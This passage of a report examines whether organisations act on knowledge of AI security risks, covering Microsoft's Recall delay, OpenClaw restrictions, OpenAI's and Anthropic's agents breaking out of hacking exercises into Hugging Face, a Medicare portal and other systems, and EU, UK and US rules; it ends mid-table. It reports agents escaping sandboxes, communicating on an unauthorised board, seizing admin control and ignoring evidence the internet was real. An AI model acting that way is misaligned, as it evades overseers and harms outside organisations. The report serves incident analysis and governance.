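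| What the trial measures | Without the course | With the course | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who choose narrow permissions | 30% | 50% | 91 managers |
| Managers who choose narrow permissions | 30% | 40% | 353 managers |
| Companies that suffer a breach in a year | 5% | 2.5% | 902 companies |

Researchers would do better to measure decisions than breaches, because a trial that waited for breaches would need about 1,800 companies even if the course halved the risk. People who took the course could also pass its lessons to colleagues who were meant to go without them, so the researchers could assign whole companies to one group or the other. If four managers took part from each company and their choices were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.3), detecting the rise from 30 to 50 per cent would take about 44 companies in each group, which is manageable.

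The researchers would also have to decide how to teach managers about attacks. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people about why professionals in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector adopt AI tools. One participant thought that personal stories and past experience usually sway people more than an AI system's recommendation does. Stories and experience might also persuade managers more than statistics about attacks, so some managers could watch a hostile email take over a copy of the system they plan to buy, while others read the success rates. Participants in all four fields had also grown more positive about AI tools as they used them more. The interviews were not about security, but if familiarity also makes managers less cautious, the researchers would need to check the settings again after six months.

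A game could change who pays for a breach more easily than a trial in real companies could. *Decisions & Disruptions 2* (2023), a proposed successor to the Lego game, would suit any industry, include an element of chance and record players' decisions in detail. Researchers could build a version around an email assistant and give the threat assessment free to only half the teams, which would provide the comparison that the original game lacks. Within each half, some teams could win a prize based on the whole company's results, and others a prize based only on their own department's. If knowledge changed decisions only among teams with the company-wide prize, training alone would probably change little at the broker.

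The broker would also need to know whether a course works better than a quicker alternative. A third group of companies could skip the teaching and use a short form that automatically refers risky systems to the security team. If the form led to equally narrow permissions, managers wouldn't need to spend an hour on the course.

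## What did organisations do once an attack was known?

Without such a trial, the next best evidence is what organisations have done after learning of a weakness. A company that changed its plans before anybody outside noticed the problem probably did so because of what it had learned, but one that waited until newspapers or a government noticed may have acted for other reasons.

Microsoft learned of weaknesses in a product it was about to release, and several companies learned of risks in a tool their staff wanted to use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. No criminal directed those agents, so the incidents fall outside AI security in the strict sense, but staff still had to recognise a warning, pass it on and find somebody with the authority to stop the work.

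### Microsoft delays Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots of a PC so the user can search them later with AI. It planned to release Recall on 18 June with its new Copilot+ PCs. Security researchers examined an early version. According to the news report *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, someone using a PC could access every other user's screenshots without administrator rights, and Recall did little to remove sensitive details. HotHardware's *Microsoft Flips Off AI Recall After Alarming Privacy Backlash Concerns* reports that one researcher, Alexander Hagenah, said getting the screenshots took no great skill.

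Microsoft announced changes to Recall on 7 June 2024, eleven days before the planned release, in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*. CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs* lists them. Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. The user would have to sign in with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the computer would decrypt the screenshots only after that check.

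Microsoft then decided to offer Recall first to members of the Windows Insider Program, who volunteer to try unfinished software. It described a new security design on 27 September in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), and on 31 October it said it needed more time. It began releasing Recall to all owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, about ten months later than planned, and kept it switched off by default.

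Microsoft's engineers designed the screenshot store, so they presumably knew how the screenshots were kept. They may not have considered what a thief could do with them, or someone may have raised the point and lost the argument. Either way, Microsoft was going ahead with the release until outsiders published their findings. Pavan Davuluri, the vice president who announced the changes, wrote that the company had "heard a clear signal" that it could improve the safeguards, which sounds more like a response to criticism than to a newly discovered flaw.

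Publicity explains only part of Microsoft's response. If Microsoft had only wanted to quieten its critics, it could have made Recall optional and released it in June. But it also spent months redesigning the feature, and it needed the researchers' findings to know what to repair. It could expect the same researchers to test the new version. Delay was easier because no customer had the feature yet, so Microsoft could postpone the release instead of withdrawing a product people were using.

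### Companies restrict OpenClaw

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and MoltBot, is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to act on its own initiative, based on what it knows about the user's life. On a work laptop, it would probably read private data, take in text from strangers and be able to send messages, the combination Willison warns against.

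In January 2026, Jason Grad, an executive at a technology start-up, sent his 20 employees a late-night message calling OpenClaw unvetted and high-risk. He told them to keep it off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. An executive at Meta warned his team that they could lose their jobs if they ran it on their regular work laptops. WIRED reported both warnings in February, and Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes the report.

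The evidence for other restrictions is weaker. It comes from *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, a blog post by the security company Adversa AI. The post reports bans at three South Korean technology firms and limits in China, where local governments were also offering subsidies of up to 5 million yuan to businesses that built on OpenClaw. Adversa wants companies to buy protection for agents instead of banning them, so it has a reason to present the bans as a crude first reaction.

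| Who acted | What they restricted | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad's start-up | Company hardware and work accounts | Nobody had vetted the tool | WIRED, through Slashdot |
| An executive at Meta | His team's regular work laptops | Fear of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, or an internal incident | WIRED, through Slashdot; OECD; Adversa |
| Naver, Kakao and Karrot | Corporate networks | Risks that were hard to manage or control | Adversa |
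| China's industry ministry | Banks, state-owned companies and government agencies | Security risks | Adversa |

The sources disagree about how widely Meta banned the OpenClaw agent and why. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, lists Meta among the companies that banned it. WIRED's account, as quoted by Slashdot, covers one executive and his own team. The OECD summary attributes the decision to fears about what might happen, while Adversa reports that it followed an internal incident. It is therefore unclear whether the decision was made before the agent caused harm or in response to it.

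Grad's message is the clearest case in which a manager acted without waiting for harm or publicity about his own company. He needed to know only that nobody at the company had checked OpenClaw, not how somebody might attack it. His staff had not come to depend on the agent, so he gave up much less by restricting it than the broker's head of claims would if she lost her automatic replies.

Knowing the risks did not prevent every accident. In late February Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, described how OpenClaw suddenly began deleting her messages in bulk while she was trying it out. No attacker was involved, and she may have been experimenting deliberately, but few people would have been better placed to foresee the problem.

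Companies had restricted AI tools this way before. Samsung barred employees from using chatbots such as ChatGPT on company devices in 2023, after engineers pasted confidential source code into one. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised security chiefs to block AI browsers, which let a model click and type on web pages for the user, until the risks were better understood.

All of these restrictions are hard to enforce, because an employee can install the agent on a personal laptop and forward work email to it. That is presumably why Grad mentioned accounts as well as hardware. None of the reports measured how many people complied.

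### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI tests how well its new models can hack by giving them exercises in an isolated environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. In July 2026, agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two documents describe what the staff noticed and what they did about it.

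| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking exercise and found the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the exercise was not necessary |
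| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software store | They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaw |
| 7 July | The leaders still did not know how much the messages mattered | OpenAI resumed its hacking exercises |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
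| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | They stopped the exercises and told Hugging Face |
| 25 July | The investigation was under way | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, about a day after the exercises resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. By then the agents had also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

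Two groups of staff had noticed the messages before the outage, one in late May and one on 27 June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage had not heard about the messages. They treated the outage as a fault in one piece of software, repaired the fault sensibly and reported it to JFrog, the company that made the software. But they then restarted the same kind of exercise with the same kind of agents, and the agents found another flaw.

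The decision on 27 June is harder to judge. OpenAI uses these exercises to test whether a model can carry out attacks, so the responders may have thought that signs of an attack were normal. They advised against stopping, and it is unclear from OpenAI's account who could have ordered a stop if they had recommended one. A pause that day, two weeks before the break-in, might not have prevented it. When OpenAI took the software offline on 5 July, this delayed the agents by only a few days because nobody had yet recognised the wider pattern.

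Outsiders have not checked much of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents did, but only between 7 and 13 July. That period leaves out the observations in May, the advice on 27 June and the repair on 5 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

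### The rules OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI has since connected its monitoring to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff who are paged can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to stop an exercise automatically if nobody answers.

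Under the new rule, work can continue only after somebody shows that there is no problem, whereas on 27 June somebody had to make a case for stopping. The responders that day traced the alert to real activity, so the rule would have required them to pause. A similar rule would also help at the broker, where a claims handler who noticed something strange on a Saturday would have had no authority to switch the assistant off.

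OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it developed that monitoring after studying the incident and improved it to detect this kind of behaviour, so the estimate doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch something new. Responders had also received an alert two weeks before the break-in, but it didn't stop anything, so the duty to pause probably matters more than earlier warning.

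OpenAI also plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who can pause work, isolate systems, arrange for affected organisations to be told and approve a restart. This strongly suggests that its staff did not always know who could make those decisions, even though the company had many people who understood attacks, probably more than almost any other organisation.

The Hugging Face attack delayed some of OpenAI's most advanced training runs. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, noted that OpenAI had put its largest planned run on hold while it checked new safeguards. But OpenAI says it tightened its controls partly because of the abilities of Astra, a model it was about to release.

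OpenAI began to stop the exercises before the public knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its role secret, so knowing about the attack may not have been its only reason to stop.

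### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's agents had also broken into an Australian government website in June, but OpenAI did not yet know it. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

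| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 1 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the weakness | 4 |
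| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 4 |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past training and testing runs and found the incident. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident 38 days after the latest date on which OpenAI could have recorded it. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those days and Services Australia for nine.

OpenAI's security team knew what had happened, so ignorance doesn't explain the 29 days. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that staff chose the recipient because they saw the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They wrote to an address where the public reports security flaws. Their email offered a briefing, but its subject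 was a security vulnerability, and someone skimming the inbox could have taken it for an ordinary bug report.

OpenAI's technical staff understood the attack but misjudged its political importance, although executives are usually the ones who need to learn more about attacks. Somebody in government relations would probably have seen at once why it mattered that a foreign company's software had broken into a national health service. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a page on a news aggregator, reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the government received formal notice. If Altman had not yet heard about the breach, the news had not reached the top of his company after about three weeks.

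Services Australia lost time in a similar way. It has a security team that works around the clock, but staff checked the public inbox only once a day. They started assessing the email on a Friday afternoon and began to verify it on the Monday. The agency's CISO gave other technology executives an early warning that day, but the Prime Minister's office did not hear until the end of the week. Someone who read only the first email might not have known that it needed to be escalated.

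Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later in September and criticised the delay. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had apologised and announced an Australian task force. At the hearing, Kwon called the response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

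OpenAI's next notification came within 48 hours, down from 29 days, when it told the government of New South Wales about another agent's intrusion. Kwon attributed the speed to real-time monitoring of models during tests. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the agent had entered a research database belonging to the state's crime statistics office. The faster notification came after a prime minister had complained in public, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the complaint.

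Even so, OpenAI deserves some credit for sending the first email. Australian rules currently let companies decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. No newspaper was asking about Medicare at the time. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might not have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by then.

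### Anthropic moves engineers, then finds its own incidents

Anthropic made its most expensive change before it knew of any break-in by its models. In early April 2026 its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Each team had to meet certain conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic gave this account on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when it had good reason to emphasise its earlier precautions, and no outsider has confirmed the details. If the account is accurate, this is the best example here of people giving up something valuable because they understood a threat.

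Anthropic says the same effort had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises run by an outside partner, because someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and reported three incidents on 30 July. By then the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to the letter in which Casar asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reading the logs.

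Anthropic then paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners, and briefly paused its own. It also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic now asks every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the environment is sealed before each test and to monitor the model while it works.

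While collecting records for an independent review by METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the company's first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to treat the real internet as part of a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic had published quickly so that others would know, and got some of the story wrong as a result, whereas OpenAI waited almost a month in the Medicare case before telling anyone.

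### Knowledge or pressure?

The table sets each decision beside what people outside the organisation knew when it was made.

| Decision | What insiders knew | What outsiders knew | What the decision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft changes and delays Recall | The researchers' findings, perhaps more | The same findings | A headline feature, for ten months |
| Grad bars OpenClaw | Nobody had vetted it | General warnings about the tool | Very little |
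| OpenAI lets the exercise continue, 27 June | Agents were misusing internal systems | Nothing | Nothing at the time |
| OpenAI repairs the software and restarts, 5 to 7 July | Agents had taken control of it | Nothing | About two days of testing |
| OpenAI stops the model, 25 July | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | The same | Research on its most capable systems |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | An agent had entered the portal | Nothing about Medicare | Risk to its reputation |
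| Anthropic moves 150 engineers, April | Its defences were falling behind | Nothing about the break-ins | Months of product work |

Insiders often acted on what they knew when doing so took little effort. For example, Grad sent a message, and OpenAI's responders repaired a flaw. Most of the expensive decisions came after outsiders had found out. This roughly fits the broker's example, in which the head of claims would act on knowledge alone only if the precaution cost less than her share of the expected loss. Publicity increases that share, because a company that ignores a widely known problem can expect to lose more when something goes wrong.

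Neither Anthropic's April decision nor OpenAI's email to Services Australia fits this pattern. Anthropic was working on a model that it thought well-resourced attackers would want to steal, so it expected to bear much of the loss itself. OpenAI may have reasoned that the breach would come out eventually because so many people were studying its agents after the Hugging Face attack. Neither explanation is certain, and each company might simply have done what its staff thought was right.

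Legal duties seem to have had little direct effect on these decisions. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police had not begun investigating the Medicare breach, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Australian government announced in November that it would make reporting compulsory, but OpenAI had already changed its practice by then. OpenAI may have expected such a law, and Kwon told the hearing that the company would support one. Customers' influence is harder to trace. Microsoft had buyers to persuade when it redesigned Recall, but it was also responding to criticism from researchers and the press.

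Publicity also spreads knowledge, so the two causes are hard to separate. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The announcement gave OpenAI something to compare with its own alerts, and OpenAI's disclosure five days later prompted Anthropic to search its records. OpenAI's wider search then uncovered the Medicare breach. Without Hugging Face's announcement, some of these organisations would not have known there was anything to act on, however willing they were.

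A private warning would better test whether knowledge alone leads to a repair. When a researcher tells a company about a flaw and promises not to publish for some months, the company has the knowledge without the bad press. OpenAI gave JFrog such a warning on 6 July, and the two companies later worked together to check the repairs. JFrog might still have expected the flaw to become public, and it had customers to protect. This case shows that private knowledge can lead to a repair, but not how often it does.

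### The decisions nobody hears about

All of these cases became public because something went wrong. When a company learns of an attack, carries on and suffers no harm, journalists have nothing to report and its managers have no reason to mention it. The advice on 27 June is an example. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, probably nobody outside OpenAI would have heard that staff had received a warning and let the exercise run.

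Suppose that 200 companies learn that an AI tool is dangerous. Fifty restrict it and 150 keep using it. Journalists hear about ten of the companies that restricted it, because executives are happy to talk about being careful. They hear about only three of those that kept using it, because those three suffered a breach. Someone who counted the published cases would find that ten companies out of 13, or 77 per cent, had acted on the warning, when the true share is 25 per cent.

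Published cases can also understate how well organisations respond, because companies fix many weaknesses without announcing it. For example, a product manager might narrow an assistant's permissions after reading about prompt injection. Unreported failures are also missing from published cases, and they are probably harder to find because companies have more reason to hide them. Interviews that promise anonymity can uncover a few, such as the case of managers who ordered testers to stop attacking their weather prediction system.

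Compulsory reporting would fill part of the gap. Infobae reports that the Australian plan covers misbehaviour by AI models as well as security breaches, so a laboratory might have to report something like the events of late June even if nobody outside it was harmed. But the plan would not cover a company that learned its settings were dangerous and did not change them. If the broker's security staff warned the chief operating officer about the claims mailbox and she kept the wide permissions, nobody outside the company would find out unless a criminal used them.

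## What do laws and official frameworks require, and of whom?

If the broker's chief operating officer kept the wide permissions after a warning, she probably wouldn't break any binding AI-specific rule. Governments have published many AI rules since 2023, but most are voluntary, and the binding ones mainly cover high-risk uses and the largest models. Some call for people to learn about attacks, others specify who must monitor a system or answer for it, and few do both.

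### Guidance that asks managers to know about attacks

In November 2023 the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidelines for secure AI system development. One of the first recommendations is to raise staff awareness of threats. According to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development*, this applies to system owners and senior leaders as well as developers and data scientists. Owners and leaders should understand the threats and the available protections. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* says users should get guidance on the security risks specific to AI, for example within their existing security training.

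The guidelines come close to the proposal that non-specialists need threat awareness. The NCSC wrote them mainly for companies, like the broker's supplier, that provide AI systems built on a model hosted by someone else, but it also urged managers, decision-makers and risk owners to read them. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

The UK government's 2025 code of practice is voluntary but more demanding. To claim to follow it, an organisation must include AI security in its cyber security training, tailor that training to each person's role and require all staff to keep up with new AI threats. The rule on roles could cover a procurement officer, but the code does not list the roles, so a company that has never heard of prompt injection would probably not think to include procurement.

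Two other rules in the code could help people consider attacks when they make decisions, even without a training course. A developer that cannot resolve a threat has to tell the system operator, which has to tell the system's users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so the broker's supplier would have had to warn the broker. The warning would still have to reach the product manager and not just the person who pays the invoices. The operator also has to repeat its threat analysis whenever somebody introduces or changes a setting. If the head of claims asked to lift a restriction during a week of storms, somebody would have to reconsider the risk first.

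The code is less clear about the choice of use. It requires a documented assessment of security risks when an organisation decides whether to *create* an AI system, but the broker bought one. For a bought system, the main duties are to examine the provider, assess the risks of outside components and test the system before deployment. The broker checked its supplier's certificates but did no testing of its own.

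ETSI, a European standards body, has turned the code into a technical specification. The NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, describe a plan to upgrade the specification to a European Standard that would fit with the EU's AI Act. ETSI has since published that standard as EN 304 223. A company that follows a European Standard can be legally presumed to comply with the AI Act only if the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal for that purpose.

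### The EU's duty to teach staff about AI

Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since February 2025. It covers AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way and recognise their risks. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own names, and to deployers, which use them at work. The broker would be a deployer. Even if the broker is based in the UK, the law could apply when the assistant's replies go to customers in Ireland.

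The wording of the AI literacy duty changed on 27 July 2026, when an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones.

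The European Commission first proposed that governments should merely encourage companies to teach their staff. Legislators rejected this, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the final version as an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary one. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, says the change replaced an obligation of result with one of effort. This overstates the change, because the old wording already required only a company's best effort.

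A company could satisfy Article 4 without teaching anybody about attacks. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, suggests starting with the basics of AI and its general opportunities and risks, then covering the particular systems in use, and finally training people for their roles. It leaves the content to the company. A course on inaccurate answers, discrimination and copyright would fit this outline, and the head of claims could finish it without learning that the assistant may follow instructions in a stranger's email.

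Article 4 may also leave out some of the people who decide to deploy AI. The law defines literacy as what helps people "make an informed deployment" of AI, but the duty to train covers staff and others who deal with the operation and use of the systems. That clearly includes the broker's claims handlers and product manager, but it might not include the procurement officer who chose the supplier or the chief operating officer who signed the approval, although a court could read the words more broadly.

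The consequences of ignoring Article 4 are also mild. MuchSkills reports that the AI Act's article on penalties does not list a breach of Article 4 as a separate ground for a fine. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a failure of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, and advises companies to keep training records. So a company that trains nobody is most likely to face trouble after something has gone wrong.

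### Training for directors

NIS2, an EU directive on the cyber security of important services such as energy, transport and health care, requires members of management bodies to take training so that they can identify risks and judge security practices. Under Article 20 they must also approve and oversee the company's security measures, and they can be held liable if the company breaches its security duties. The EU sets high maximum fines for those breaches but leaves the penalty for skipping the training to national law. For the most important organisations, authorities can ask for a temporary ban on a chief executive who does not fix failings.

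Directives take effect through national laws, so the exact duties vary by country. The Commission has proposed changes to NIS2, which were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to financial firms across the EU since January 2025. Article 5 gives the management body ultimate responsibility for managing the firm's technology risks. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training suited to those risks. An AI email assistant that opens customer files is part of a firm's technology, so a director who had never heard of prompt injection would struggle to show they had met this duty.

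Neither law explicitly covers attacks on AI in these articles, but both apply to the right people, the members of the management body. A chief operating officer who sits on that body can't delegate the learning to the security team. Both laws place the duty on the management body as a whole, so a CISO's personal liability depends on other rules.

The broker would probably fall outside both laws even if it moved to the EU. NIS2 does not list insurance among its sectors, and DORA exempts small and medium-sized insurance intermediaries, roughly those with fewer than 250 staff. The broker's closest binding duty comes from UK data protection law, which requires it to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. The regulator can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law does not require any particular person at the broker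 to understand attacks, but the company would be accountable for the stolen files.

### Who has to watch a high-risk system

Article 26 of the AI Act assigns work to organisations that use high-risk AI systems. These are systems in certain listed uses, such as setting the price of life and health insurance, and systems that serve as safety parts in regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows what a deployer will have to do:

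- give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a serious risk;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

The first duty requires the overseer to have both knowledge and authority, so a company could not name someone who has no power to act. To meet the second duty, a company would also need to know who can switch the system off, which few organisations in ISACA's poll had written down and regularly tested. But the law leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it does not specify whether the CISO, the head of claims or someone else should do the job.

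The provider of a high-risk system has a more specific security duty than the company that buys it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. The buyer benefits from this protection but has no equivalent duty to understand the attacks.

These rules do not yet apply. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety parts in products. They will generally not cover a system already in service by then unless its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore delay compliance by several years by buying a system early and changing it as little as possible. Once the rules apply, a deployer that breaks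 them could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

An assistant that answers emails about burst pipes is probably not high-risk in this legal sense, although it can expose 60,000 files. The law classifies systems mainly by their purpose, but the harm an attacker can do depends more on what the system can access.

### Who answers for risk at the laboratories

The EU is more specific about companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for models that pose a risk of large-scale harm, which the EU calls systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to divide responsibility into four parts.

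| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A risk or audit committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on their work | A chief risk officer or similar executive who does not run research or products |
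| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal audit, with outside reviewers where appropriate |

Under this scheme, the people who launch a model are also responsible for its risk. At the broker, the head of claims would be accountable for what the assistant does, and someone outside her department would check her decisions. Under the code, each role should also have enough money, staff and information.

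Signing the code is voluntary, but a laboratory that doesn't sign still has to assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, and has to show in some other way that it does. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the Commission has to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

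The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026) is a one-page document with no such law behind it. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

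The companies can choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common, government-appointed auditor or single way of testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and would "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. A company that misses these dates faces embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls this a light regulatory approach in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

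The accord still adds something, because Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code in 2025, has now promised outside audits and a board committee. One of the controls is meant to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. But an audit of whether monitoring works might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the alert did reach OpenAI's staff on 27 June, and they then advised that the exercise could continue. The published commitments do not specify who has the power or the duty to stop such an exercise.

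| Text | Whom it addresses | What they have to know or do | If they don't | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | Mainly providers of AI systems | Owners and leaders understand threats | Nothing | Voluntary |
| UK code of practice | Developers, system operators, those who control data | Train staff by role, analyse threats, test | Nothing | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Support staff's AI literacy | Possible liability after harm | In force, softened in July 2026 |
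| NIS2, Article 20 | Management of important services | Take training, approve and oversee security | Liability, depending on national law | In force through national laws |
| DORA, Article 5 | Management of financial firms | Keep up knowledge, answer for technology risk | Penalties from financial regulators | In force |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent overseers, monitor, suspend | Fines | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
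| EU code for general-purpose models | Laboratories that sign it | Divide responsibility for systemic risk | They must show compliance with the AI Act another way | Voluntary, with binding duties behind it |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | Embarrassment | Voluntary |

### One complete approval gate

None of these texts describes a full approval gate for a company like the broker. The US government has one for its own computer systems, called the authorisation to operate. The law requires federal agencies to protect their systems, and the White House budget office requires a senior official to authorise each system before it runs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the steps in its Risk Management Framework.

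The system owner, usually the manager who needs the system, first describes it and the data it handles. The owner then rates the harm a failure could do as low, moderate or high. That rating determines a starting set of protections from a NIST catalogue. The agency can adjust this set, and the owner records the choices in a security plan. An assessor then tests whether the protections work. For systems rated moderate or high, the assessor has to be independent, so that owners don't assess their own work. The owner lists every remaining weakness, with a repair date and a person responsible.

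All of this goes to the authorising official, a senior manager with the authority to accept the risk for the agency. The official can refuse permission or grant it, often with conditions and an end date. Staff can help prepare the decision, but the official cannot delegate signing it, which formally accepts the risk. The owner must then keep monitoring the system and report important changes, and the official can withdraw permission if the risk becomes too great.

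The table applies these steps to the claims assistant.

| Step | Who would do it at the broker | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
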